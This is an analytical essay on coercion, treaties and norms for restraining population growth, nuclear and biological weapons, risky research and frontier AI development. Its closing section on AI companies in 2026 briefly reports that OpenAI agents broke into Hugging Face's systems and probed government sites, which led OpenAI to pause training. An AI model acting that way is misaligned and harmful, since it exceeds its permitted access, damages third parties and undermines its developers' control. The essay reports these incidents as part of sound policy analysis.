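Gandhi called an election for March 1977. Her Congress party fell from the 352 seats it had won in 1971 to 154, and both she and Sanjay lost their own contests. Congress won no seats in Uttar Pradesh and Bihar, two of the northern states where the sterilisation campaign had been harsh, but it did well in much of the south. The result can't be attributed to sterilisation alone, because voters were also judging the arrests and the censorship, and the opposition was weaker in the south. It is still the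 closest there has been to a test of whether a majority would agree to Hardin's mutual coercion.

In the year after the election, sterilisations fell below one million. Vasectomy never recovered its place in Indian family planning, and later programmes relied overwhelmingly on sterilising women. Sterilisation targets and payments lasted into the 1990s, so some pressure remained. But no government repeated the campaign of 1976, and Indian fertility kept falling, from about five children per woman in the early 1970s to 2.0 in the national survey of 2019 to 2021.

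### China before and after the one-child policy

China's leaders faced no elections, and they kept up birth limits for decades. Whyte, Wang and Cai (2015), in *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy*, argue that most accounts date the start of these limits ten years too late. In 1971 the State Council set targets for slower population growth, and officials began a campaign under the slogan "later, longer, fewer". In cities, women had to wait until 25 to marry and men until 27 or 28, and the ages were slightly lower in the countryside. Couples had to leave at least four years between births and could have at most two children in a city or three in a village.

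Whyte and colleagues describe coercion in this campaign, which some demographers have called largely voluntary. Birth-planning workers in every village and urban workplace kept records of each woman's births, contraception and often her menstrual cycle. Officials harassed women with unapproved pregnancies until they agreed to an abortion, and threatened to deny the baby the household registration that gave access to rations and school. Medical statistics show that the pressure came in waves. Insertions of intrauterine devices rose from 6.2 million in 1971 to 14 million in 1973, and female sterilisations rose from 2.5 million in 1978 to 5.3 million in 1979.

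Births fell unusually fast. The total fertility rate, which is the number of children a woman would have if current birth rates at each age held throughout her life, dropped from nearly six in 1970 to between 2.7 and 2.8 at the end of the decade. Even Whyte and colleagues, who are severe critics of the programme, say that coercion "played the dominant role" in this decline. The case is evidence against the claim that coercive limits never work.

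The leadership went further in 1980 partly because of the Western writing on limits discussed above. Song Jian, a missile scientist with access to computers and good political connections, had read *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report by a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that used a computer model to project economic and population collapse. His group calculated that China's best population a century later would be 700 million or less. It also warned that there would be more than 4 billion Chinese by 2080 if women kept having three children each. This projection assumed that the number of children people wanted would stay the same for a hundred years, although China's fertility had halved in the previous ten.

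China enforced the one-child limit with much more coercion than before, but at first fertility fell little further. In 1983 alone Chinese medical workers carried out 20.7 million sterilisations and 14.4 million abortions. Fertility fluctuated for most of the 1980s. The government had relaxed the rules on late marriage in 1980, which brought forward many first births, and after 1984 it allowed most rural couples a second child if their first was a girl. The lasting fall below replacement began near the end of the decade, when the party made meeting birth targets a condition of promotion for local officials. By 2015 the fertility rate was perhaps 1.4 or 1.5 births per woman.

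### How many births did China prevent?

Chinese officials have said that the one-child policy prevented 400 million births. The number goes back to a study that the birth-planning commission sponsored in the late 1990s. Its researchers drew a straight line through China's birth rates from 1950 to 1970, extended it to 1998, and calculated that it implied 338 million more births than actually occurred. A straight line fits the 1950–1970 rates poorly, since they fell from 34 per 1,000 people in 1957 to 18 in the famine year of 1961 and then jumped to 43 in 1963.

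*Is Demography Just a Numerical Exercise?* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2018) describes how the commission used the result. By 2006 leading demographers wanted to phase out the policy, and the commission's survival was in doubt. Its minister then announced that birth control had prevented 400 million births since 1970. Three years later, at the Copenhagen climate conference, a vice-minister repeated the number as a Chinese contribution to limiting global warming. Around that time the starting date moved from 1970 to 1980, which credited the one-child policy with the births said to have been prevented in the 1970s as well.

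To show how poor the straight-line projection was, Whyte and colleagues looked at 16 countries, including Brazil, Thailand and South Korea, whose birth rates had been close to China's in 1970. By 1998 their average had fallen to 22 per 1,000 without compulsory birth limits, while the projection for China was 28. They called the official claim "entirely bogus" but gave no estimate of their own.

In *The Astonishing Population Averted by China's Birth Restrictions*, the demographer Daniel Goodkind (2017) estimated how large China's population would have been without the restrictions. He started from the population in 1970, assumed that fertility then fell at the pace seen in the 16 countries the critics had used, and compared the result with the real population. He repeated the calculation using the pace in Vietnam, which he thought the country most like China, and in India.

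| China's fertility follows | Fewer people by 2005 | By 2015 | By 2060 (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | 257 million | 362 million | 705 million |
| The 16 countries | 381 million | 520 million | 945 million |
| India | 639 million | 940 million | 2,095 million |

Goodkind considers India's population too poorly educated for a fair comparison and takes the other two comparisons as the plausible range. Vietnam introduced a two-child limit in the late 1980s, with milder fines than China's, so that row compares China's policy with a gentler one. The later figures include the children and grandchildren that people who were never born would have had, so they keep rising after the limits end.

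Wang and colleagues replied that anyone can get a large number by choosing a distant end date, and that they had picked the 16 countries to expose a bad calculation, not to model China. They also pointed out that even Goodkind's figures for 2005 fall short of the official 400 million. They do, but 381 million is close enough that "entirely bogus" seems too strong for the original claim, which covered the whole programme from 1970.

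The harder dispute concerns the one-child policy alone, to which Goodkind attributes about 400 million of his 520 million. He estimated that births prevented in the 1970s left China with 122 million fewer people by 2015, and attributed the rest to the years after 1980. This makes sense only if fertility would otherwise have climbed back towards the level of the 16 countries. Goodkind thinks it would have, because the break-up of collective farms weakened the officials who enforced the limits, and couples wanted to make up for births they had postponed. His critics assume it would have stayed near its 1979 level and then fallen as the country grew richer. Nobody can observe which would have happened. His method also counts the effects of anything else that set China apart from the 16 countries after 1980 as effects of policy, including economic growth faster than any of theirs.

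As evidence that birth quotas had a large effect, Goodkind notes that China's income per head was only $2,880 in international dollars when its fertility fell to 1.5, whereas Taiwan's was over $27,000 at the same fertility level. More recent figures make income look like a weaker guide to fertility than he supposed. Qazinform reports fertility of 1.01 in Colombia in 2025, 1.35 in Iran and 1.45 in Tunisia in 2024, all without birth quotas. But fertility in those countries fell this low a generation later than in China, so they don't explain why China's fell so early.

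Gietel-Basten, Han and Cheng (2019), in *Assessing the impact of the "one-child policy" in China*, tried to remove human choice from the comparison. A program used data on 63 other countries to select the weighted mixture that most resembled China before each policy in fertility, income, schooling, life expectancy and a few other respects. They used the later course of this "synthetic China" to estimate what would have happened without the policy, and found that the campaign of the 1970s had a large effect and the one-child policy a much smaller one. Goodkind (2019), in *Formal comment on "Assessing the impact of the 'one-child policy' in China"*, objected that people still have to choose which characteristics to match, and that these choices led to an underestimate. The finding is also limited to comparing the one-child policy with a China that kept the earlier rules, which Gietel-Basten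 and colleagues call "mild" and which Whyte and colleagues show were not.

Judging by these studies, coercion since 1971 probably left China with hundreds of millions fewer people than it would otherwise have had, but the harshest part of it quite possibly added little to this reduction. Whyte and colleagues add that China's East Asian neighbours also reached very low fertility, but through economic growth and voluntary programmes.

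### Kerala, Tamil Nadu and Brazilian television

In *Population: Delusion and Reality* (1994) and *Development as Freedom* (1999), the economist Amartya Sen similarly compared China with Kerala, a southern Indian state with high female literacy, good basic health care and no compulsory limit on births. Between 1979 and 1991, fertility fell from 2.8 to 2.0 births per woman in China, from 3.0 to 1.8 in Kerala and from 3.5 to 2.2 in neighbouring Tamil Nadu. Sen's explanation was that women with schooling, paid work and a reasonable expectation that their children will survive want fewer births and have more say in the matter. He also noted that Kerala had not seen the rise in deaths among baby girls that accompanied China's one-child policy.

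Goodkind objects that Kerala is an outlier, with far more education than most of India, so comparing China with it makes China's programme look weaker than it was. This is a fair point about estimates of births averted, but it has less force against Sen's main argument, because education was the cause he proposed. China was also much closer to Kerala in education than India as a whole was, with adult literacy in 2001 at 86 per cent in China and 58 per cent in India, according to Goodkind's table. And Tamil Nadu, where schooling was less exceptional, did almost as well. Its family-planning programme paid people to accept sterilisation, so it was "voluntary" in the sense that it imposed no penalties, but people still faced pressure. The two states can't show how quickly a poor country with little schooling could follow them, since Kerala had been building schools for girls since the nineteenth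 century.

Sen explains falling fertility by changes in women's circumstances. In *Soap Operas and Fertility* (2012), the economists Eliana La Ferrara, Alberto Chong and Suzanne Duryea tested whether images alone can change what people want. Brazil had no official programme to limit births, yet its fertility fell from 5.8 births per woman in 1970 to 2.9 in 1991. Over those years the Globo network, which dominated production of the country's evening soap operas, extended its signal area by area. In 115 serials broadcast between 1965 and 1999, 72 per cent of the leading female characters under fifty had no children and 21 per cent had one.

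La Ferrara and colleagues used census data to compare births in the same areas before and after Globo's signal arrived, with areas still without it as a control. Where women could receive Globo, their chance of giving birth in a given year was about half a percentage point lower, or about 5 per cent. This is roughly the drop associated with one or two more years of schooling. The effect was largest among poorer women and women in the middle or late part of their childbearing years, which suggests that it came more from viewers stopping having children earlier than from starting later.

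Globo did not choose its areas at random, so its signal might have followed some other change that lowered births, such as new roads or jobs. The researchers checked for this and found that births did not fall in the years just before the signal came. A rival network that showed mostly imported programmes had no comparable effect. Parents in areas with Globo were also much more likely to name babies after characters in that year's serials, which is good evidence that they were watching the serials and were influenced by them.

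The result is convincing, but an effect of 5 per cent explains only a little of the fall in Brazilian fertility, which halved in two decades. Contraceptives and sterilisation were also available to women who wanted them, so viewers whose wishes changed could act on them. No one planned the effect. The writers wanted an audience, and characters without children were probably easier to write plots for. If a government commissioned serials to reduce births, viewers might be less receptive once they noticed the purpose. Gietel-Basten and colleagues mention Brazil when they admit that their own method cannot separate a change of outlook between generations from the effects of income and schooling. Part of what looks like "development" in the Chinese dispute may therefore be similar cultural change.

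### Can a state bring the old wishes back?

China has spent the past decade trying to reverse the effects of its birth limits. It allowed all couples two children from the end of 2015 and three from 2021. There were already signs that this would not be enough. In some surveys around 2008, most parents in Jiangsu and Shanghai who had permission for a second child said they intended to have only one, usually because of the expense. Goodkind suspects that thirty years of enforcement had helped to create this preference, even if the parents didn't think of it that way, and if he is right, coercion produced a norm that outlasted it.

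The first relaxations raised births a little. *The effect of gradually lifting the two-child policy on demographic changes in China* compares the country with a weighted average of six others, and finds that its birth rate afterwards was 12.2 per 1,000 people, against 11.0 in the average. The gap narrowed after 2016. It was among its widest in 2012, which came before the main relaxations and was a year of the dragon, which many Chinese families consider lucky for a birth. The new rules may therefore not explain the whole gap.

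According to Global Times' *China records 7.92 million births in 2025 as birth rate declines* (2026), annual births fell from 10.6 million in 2021 to 9.0 million in 2023, rose to 9.5 million in 2024, another dragon year, then fell to 7.9 million in 2025. AP's *China's population falls again as births drop to lowest rate since 1949* (2026) gives the 2025 birth rate as 5.63 per 1,000. The government last published a fertility rate for 2020, of 1.3, and outside experts now estimate about 1.

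These results come after much official effort. Telegraph India's *China birthrate hits record low again despite aggressive push to boost fertility* describes a call by Xi Jinping, China's leader, for a "new type of marriage and childbearing culture", guidelines to reduce abortions that are not medically necessary, and a 13 per cent tax on contraceptives from January 2026. Some local officials have resumed tracking women's menstrual cycles, now to encourage pregnancy. A 28-year-old man told reporters that he would keep buying condoms, and his girlfriend said their price did not affect whether she wanted a child.

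Money may do more than exhortation to encourage births, but China has offered parents little of it. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reports that the state now pays 3,600 yuan a year, about $530, for each child under three, and that more than 25 million children had received the payment for 2026 by August. The three-year total of 10,800 yuan is about 2 per cent of the cost of raising a child to adulthood, which the YuWa Population Research Institute, a Chinese think tank, estimated in 2024 at about 538,000 yuan. The scheme only began in 2025, so that year's births are a poor test of it.

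A government willing to use more force can raise births for a time. In 1966 Romania's communist leader, Nicolae Ceaușescu, banned abortion for most women and made contraceptives very hard to get. Fertility rose from 1.9 to 3.7 children per woman within a year. Couples then found other ways, many of them dangerous, to avoid having children, and by the early 1980s the rate was back to about two. An estimated 10,000 women died from unsafe abortions before the regime fell in December 1989. The new government legalised abortion within days, and by the mid-1990s Romanian women were having fewer than 1.5 children each.

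## Dangerous technology: inspection, bans and norms

The governments of India, China and Romania could use officials, police and courts to coerce people over how many children they had, but nobody has comparable power over governments. If a state builds a new weapon, or keeps burning coal while its neighbours cut back, other states can only bargain with or threaten it. Attempts to restrain dangerous technology have therefore relied on treaties, some with inspectors and some without, and on norms among leaders, soldiers and scientists.

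### Bostrom's case for an authority over states

Even perfect policing at home would not prevent what Bostrom calls a "safe first strike" scenario, in which mutual fear drives governments into nuclear war. Stronger domestic control might make this worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on modern governments' ability to tax, conscript and spread propaganda. An authority above the states could forbid all of them to use nuclear weapons. It could order them to dismantle their arsenals and give its inspectors whatever access they needed, or it could keep some weapons of its own in case a state secretly rebuilt.

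Bostrom applies the same reasoning to free-riding. In his worse version of global warming, a state does best if others pay to cut emissions and it does not, and a strong enough authority could make every state contribute. This authority would not need anyone's consent. Bostrom accepts that, as far as the vulnerable world hypothesis goes, a single superpower would be enough if it could impose a solution in an emergency. He leaves open whether preventing the disaster this way would be worth the risk of such power falling into bad hands.

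He also concedes that a change of attitude could do a great deal to prevent war. Only a handful of governments, perhaps two, would have to become more peaceable, which is hard but much easier than converting nearly every member of the apocalyptic residual. He writes that the safe first strike would be far less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. The two countries once had a serious dispute over the Åland Islands, whose Swedish-speaking people wanted to leave Finland for Sweden. In 1921 the League of Nations awarded the islands to Finland, with guarantees for their language and self-government, and Sweden accepted the decision. The League had no army to impose it, so it could settle the dispute only because neither country was willing to fight.

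Changing attitudes helps less with free-riding. Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person who takes it some fraction of a year's income, but devastates civilisation if half the world's people take it. He guesses that a saving of less than 1 per cent might tempt half of them. If people became more altruistic, so that it took 2 per cent instead of 1, the change would prevent disaster only if the saving lay between 1 and 2 per cent. A tax that cancelled the saving would work over a much wider range, provided that every large state imposed it.

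The argument about war assumes that states with a strong incentive to strike will probably do so. Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet who said that for part of the Cold War the Americans knew where each Soviet missile submarine was and could have attacked them all at short notice. If he was right, one of the main conditions for a safe first strike was met, yet the United States did not strike. This is only weak evidence of peaceful motives, because the Soviet Union also had missiles on land and American leaders may not have trusted the tracking.

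Bostrom cites the Cold War as evidence that controls should be set up early. Both sides knew they might be annihilated, and giving up most of their weapons would have removed most of the danger and saved more than ten trillion dollars. Yet decades of negotiation produced only limited cuts.

### The plan of 1946

Governments came closest to creating such an authority in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb. The secretary of state, James Byrnes, appointed a committee under Dean Acheson to work out an American policy. Acheson recruited five consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public electricity and development agency. The others were the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and three business executives.

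In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) rejected the obvious plan, in which nations would promise not to make bombs and inspectors would check that they kept the promise. Work on nuclear power and work on bombs are the same up to a late stage, so an inspector would mostly see lawful activity and have to guess what it was for. Nations would go on competing for uranium and expertise, and each would suspect the others. Barnard and his colleagues also doubted that able scientists would want to spend their careers inspecting other people's work.

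*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would do the dangerous work itself. The authority would own or lease uranium and thorium wherever they occurred in useful quantities, and would survey the world continuously for new deposits. It would also run the plants that could produce material for bombs and do its own research, while nations could have small amounts of material for safe uses such as medicine. A government that opened its own uranium mine would be breaking the rules whatever its purpose, so inspectors would not have to prove intent. The report recommended spreading the authority's plants among many countries, so that if one government seized those on its soil, others would have warning and plants of their own. It did not prescribe a punishment.

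The plan would have required the Americans to give up their lead. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* presents this as a small sacrifice, arguing that the monopoly would end anyway and the plan would only end it sooner.

Bernard Baruch, a financier chosen by President Truman, presented a plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. Baruch kept most of the consultants' design but added "swift and sure" penalties and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto them. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would ban the bomb, destroy existing bombs within three months of the ban taking effect, and discuss controls separately. He refused to give up the veto. In July, during the talks, the United States tested two bombs at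 Bikini Atoll.

On 30 December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had no practical effect without Soviet consent, and the Soviet Union later vetoed the majority's plan in the Security Council.

Each side had asked the other to take the first irreversible step. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to an agency in which America's friends had a majority, while only America had bombs, and the Americans would have had to destroy those bombs in return for a promise. Better terms probably would not have saved the plan. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. The US Congress passed a law in August 1946 that barred sharing atomic secrets even with Britain, so the Senate might well have refused to ratify a treaty.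 Most of the scientists who had built the bomb favoured international control, but Bostrom notes that they had little influence by then.

Some people wanted to force the Soviet Union to accept international control. Bertrand Russell argued several times in the late 1940s that the West should threaten it with war if it refused. This was the single-superpower route that Bostrom's argument allows for. Truman's government did not take this route. It had few bombs and could not be confident of winning the war that might have followed.

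### Can a government create its own community?

The United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki after delegates signed the UN Charter in June 1945 but before it came into force in October. *Problem of World Government*, an editorial in a law journal, describes how atomic physicists and Supreme Court justices wondered whether the UN was out of date before it began. Many of those who thought so became world federalists, who wanted to give the UN the power to make and enforce laws. Thomas Finletter, a lawyer who had just chaired a presidential commission on air power, made their case in a 1948 lecture that appears in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *World Government*. He said a world war was inevitable unless the United States led the way in turning the UN into a limited world government very soon, and that such a war would destroy all sides, whoever won.

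The theologian Reinhold Niebuhr replied to this movement in "The Illusion of World Government" (*Foreign Affairs*, April 1949). He argued that people can't create a government by decree, unless a tyrant imposes it, and that a government can do little to unite a community that isn't already fairly united. Police and courts can deal with a few lawbreakers when most people accept the law, but they can't hold together a society split into two hostile halves. Lovin's *Grand Illusions and Modest Proposal* finds the same idea, that communities cohere before they make contracts, in an article Niebuhr had written for *The Nation*.

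Federalists often cited the American constitution, in which thirteen quarrelling states accepted a common government. Niebuhr answered that those states had already fought a war together, and that the drafters spoke of forming a "more perfect" union because they already had one. He found some similar ties across the world, including trade, a sense of moral obligation and the fear of atomic war, but he thought them weak. He argued that people fear a particular enemy more than a general catastrophe, so the bomb was as likely to make Americans and Russians distrust each other as to unite them. And if the federalists went ahead without the Soviet Union, their world government would in practice be an alliance against it.

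The federalists had several answers. Robert Hutchins, head of the University of Chicago, led a committee that drafted a world constitution in 1948. He and his colleagues thought institutions help to make a community, since people who take their disputes to the same courts gradually come to see themselves as one public. Finletter and others pointed out that they wanted only a limited government, with powers to prevent war and little else, which should need much less common feeling than a full state. They also said that a world community might take centuries to form, and that the danger from the bomb was too urgent to wait for one.

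The last answer is a reason to want a world government but does not make one possible. Hutchins was partly right, but the American constitution united people slowly and imperfectly, since the states went to war with each other in 1861, more than seventy years after ratifying it. The idea of a limited government was the best reply to Niebuhr, but a government that dealt only with armaments would have had to start with the matter on which hostile states trust one another least. By 1955, according to Lovin, American writers were still discussing world constitutional questions, but were now interested in what they could contribute to American prestige.

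Niebuhr's argument is weaker against arrangements that require less than a government. Two states that dislike each other may both gain from preventing a third from getting the bomb, and may agree to let inspectors look for it.

### Nuclear inspectors and what they found

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear materials. In return they may develop nuclear power, and the five states that had tested a weapon before 1967 promise to negotiate towards disarmament. About 190 states belong. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

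This is close to the system that Barnard and colleagues had thought inadequate, because nations keep their own plants and the inspectors check the accounts. The inspectors compare the material a government has declared with what they can measure, and they use seals and cameras between visits. For the first two decades they looked almost entirely at declared sites. After the 1991 Gulf War they discovered that Iraq, a member of the treaty, had been running a large secret weapons programme, partly at a research complex they had visited regularly. The IAEA's members then drew up an "additional protocol" in 1997, which gives inspectors more information and wider access in countries that accept it.

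In North Korea, inspectors detected a problem but other states failed to deal with it. In 1992 the IAEA's measurements did not match the government's account of how much plutonium it had produced. After years of negotiation, North Korea expelled the inspectors, and in 2006 it tested a nuclear weapon. South Africa's government, by contrast, dismantled the six bombs it had secretly built, joined the treaty in 1991 and opened its records, and inspectors were able to confirm that the programme was over.

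In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. There are nine today, but the treaty is only part of the reason. Many of the states that joined early had never wanted a bomb. West Germany and Japan relied on American protection, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan hard to stop their programmes. Making the material for a bomb is also slow and expensive. Inspection probably helped by showing governments inclined to do without the bomb that their neighbours were doing without it too, which removed one of the most common reasons for building one.

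The states that already had weapons have kept their side of the bargain less well. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000, mainly because the Cold War ended and the United States and Russia made separate agreements. The last treaty that limited their long-range weapons, New START, expired in February 2026. The IAEA also has no force of its own. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites that the agency had been inspecting. Iran then suspended its cooperation with the inspectors, which left the outside world knowing less about what Iran still had.

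### A biological ban with no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It bans its members from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectorate. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused state might have a veto.

The Soviet Union, one of the three governments with formal charge of the treaty, expanded its own programme soon after signing. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, which appeared to be a civilian drugs and vaccines enterprise, and tens of thousands of people took part. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, which some Western scientists thought plausible. The biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues were able to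 investigate in 1992, and reported in *Science* in 1994 that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. By then a senior Biopreparat scientist had defected to Britain, and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, had admitted that the programme existed.

The norm against biological weapons seems to have had some effect even without inspection, though the Soviet case is often taken as proof that such norms are worthless. The Soviet government spent a great deal on concealment, which suggests that it expected harmful consequences if others found out. Most other states seem to have kept the ban, and in recent years the US State Department has accused only Russia and North Korea of having active offensive programmes. But the norm did not stop the government most able to break it on a large scale. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, in *The Soviet Biological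 Weapons Program* (2012), also report that Soviet officials did not believe the United States had ended its own programme in 1969, although it had. Inspectors might have exposed violations and also reassured honest governments that others were complying.

It is less certain that inspectors could have found Biopreparat. Biological work needs less space than nuclear work, and vaccine makers use much of the same equipment. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for biological weapons, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose commercial and defence secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, does have inspectors, and by July 2023 they had confirmed that all the stockpiles its members had declared were destroyed. But Syria, which joined in 2013, hid part of its stock and later used chemical weapons again. Inspection has worked best on what governments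 were willing to declare, as it did at first in Iraq.

### Is there a nuclear taboo?

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Deterrence explains part of this, because an attack on a nuclear power or its ally could bring retaliation. It explains less well why the United States did not use the bomb in Vietnam, or against Iraq in 1991. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that a norm against first use developed after 1945 and that American leaders came to feel bound by it.

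She compared how American officials discussed the bomb in 1945 and during the Korean, Vietnam and Gulf Wars. They hardly debated whether to use it in 1945, but they did during the Korean War. President Eisenhower's secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, complained of a taboo against using it. His complaint is good evidence that the norm existed, since he wanted to get rid of it. By the 1960s officials gave little serious attention to using nuclear weapons in Vietnam. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush privately ruled them out, although his government hinted otherwise to deter Iraq from using chemical weapons.

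Sceptics think leaders had practical reasons for not using nuclear weapons. During the Korean War, the United States had a limited stock and worried about war with the Soviet Union. Colin Powell, the senior American general in 1991, had his staff study nuclear strikes on Iraqi troops in the desert and concluded that they would take too many weapons to be practical. The political scientist T. V. Paul describes a "tradition" of non-use, which leaders keep up because breaking it would damage their reputation and set a precedent. Tannenwald can reply that a leader's reputation would suffer only if other people thought nuclear use was wrong. This is true, but it means the restraint could weaken quickly if a leader stopped caring what other people thought.

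Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested the taboo among the American public in *Atomic Aversion* (2013). About 750 people read a news story in which al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon at a site in Syria, then chose between striking it with conventional or nuclear missiles. Both attacks would kill the same number of people, and the researchers varied only how likely each was to destroy the target. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Sagan and Valentino gave about 780 Americans a story in which Iran has attacked an American warship and the United States has invaded Iran, but its advance has stalled. The president can either press on to Tehran, losing 20,000 more American soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to force a surrender.

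| Experiment | What participants read | Preferred the nuclear strike |
|---|---|---|
| Syria, 2013 | Both kinds of missile have a 90% chance of success | 19% |
| Syria, 2013 | Nuclear 90%, conventional 70% | 39% |
| Syria, 2013 | Nuclear 90%, conventional 45% | 51% |
| Iran, 2017 | The bomb would kill 100,000 civilians | 56% |
| Iran, 2017 | The bomb would kill 2 million civilians | 48% |
| Iran, 2017 | The bomb would kill 100,000, but a compromise peace is also possible | 40% |

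Someone who held a true taboo against nuclear weapons would refuse to use them whatever the odds. In the Syrian experiment, most people preferred conventional missiles when the two kinds were equally effective, which suggests some aversion to nuclear weapons, but many chose nuclear missiles when those were more likely to succeed. In the Iranian experiment, 59 per cent said they would approve if the president had already dropped the bomb, and that figure changed little when the number of deaths was twenty times higher. Each version had fewer than 300 readers, so small differences in the table mean little, but the rise from 19 to 51 per cent is far too big to be chance.

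The experiments measured public opinion, but Tannenwald's claim is mainly about leaders. Participants could choose a nuclear attack in a minute or two, with no general or ally to argue against it. The Iranian story also made the alternatives unusually bad, and support fell to 40 per cent when readers had another way to end the war. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery, who repeated the study in *The Stopping Power of Norms* (2020), found that most Americans agreed that targeting civilians is wrong when asked directly. Even so, the experiments make it hard to believe that voters would punish a president for breaking the taboo in a war that was going badly. The restraint seems to depend on a fairly small number of people, though Bostrom cites a claim by Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear planner, that for much of the Cold War officers several ranks below the president also had authority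 to launch.

The long record of non-use is also hard to interpret because scholars disagree about how likely nuclear war was. One estimate Bostrom cites, based on near misses, puts the superpowers' chance of avoiding it at less than half. Other scholars he mentions think the danger was always very low. If the first estimate is right, luck mattered as much as any norm.

### Scientists who hold back

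Scientists have sometimes agreed to stop risky research before any government told them to. Leo Szilard had only partial success with fission research, but biologists did better in 1974. Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments that would combine DNA from different organisms, because nobody knew whether the new organisms could cause disease. Researchers appear to have kept the pause until about 140 of them met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that increased with the estimated risk, and not to do the most dangerous experiments.

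This agreement held as a norm for about two years. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned it into guidelines that laboratories had to follow to receive its funding. Conditions were favourable because few laboratories could do the experiments, most depended on public grants, and companies had not yet invested much. The feared diseases never appeared, and most biologists came to think that the original risk had been small. Asilomar is therefore evidence that scientists can restrain themselves, but not that their restraint prevented a disaster. The organisers also left biological weapons off the agenda, and Soviet scientists attended while their government was setting up Biopreparat, a biological weapons programme.

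A similar effort began in December 2024, when Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists published *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life* in *Science*, asking researchers not to create mirror bacteria. Many of the molecules in living things can have a left-handed or a right-handed form, but life on earth consistently uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. The scientists feared that immune systems and natural predators might not recognise it, and that it could then spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it. They thought nobody could make one for at least a decade. Some of them, including Adamala, had been working towards mirror cells and stopped.

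They proposed that funders should refuse to pay for such work unless new evidence showed it would be safe. They did not object to making single mirror-image molecules, some of which may be useful as medicines. Scientists discussed the proposal at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, where the main difficulty was deciding how far short of a complete organism research should stop. UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a precautionary moratorium. No treaty forbids building a mirror bacterium for peaceful research, so restraint still depends on researchers and funders.

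A norm against dangerous research should be easier to keep now than later. Bostrom points out that when many people can each act alone, somebody almost certainly will. If each of *n* laboratories independently has a probability *p* of going ahead, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1 per cent, that chance is about 10 per cent with ten laboratories and 99 per cent with five hundred. Laboratories are not really independent, because they watch one another and share journals and funders, and a norm works through those links. But it has to reach every laboratory that can do the work, and the number will grow as the techniques get cheaper.

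### AI companies in 2026

Restraint is harder for companies when it would lose them money and position. Bostrom suggested in 2019 that a race to build machine superintelligence might force the leading developer to choose between launching a system before it was safe and losing its lead to a less careful rival. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported in February that the company had dropped this promise and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

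OpenAI did pause some of its work after things had gone wrong. In July 2026, a group of its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI then stopped part of its training for two weeks. In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (AP, 2026) linked this pause to incidents over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident that it had additional safeguards. The pauses were costly, so they were not merely symbolic, but OpenAI decides when they start and end.

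In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first of these, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it. The evaluators would be the closest thing the industry has to inspectors, but they would enter only at the companies' invitation. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, even though Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety. Companies that stayed out of a coordinated slowdown would gain the same advantage that von Neumann expected cheats to gain from a ban.

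Since August 2025 the European Union's AI Act has required companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models in the EU to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to enforce these rules. It can demand information, test a model, order its withdrawal from the European market and fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also allows fines for large developers that break its safety and reporting rules. Both laws are too new to have much of a record. The European law has most force over models that companies want to sell in Europe, while several of this year's incidents involved systems that companies were still training or testing.

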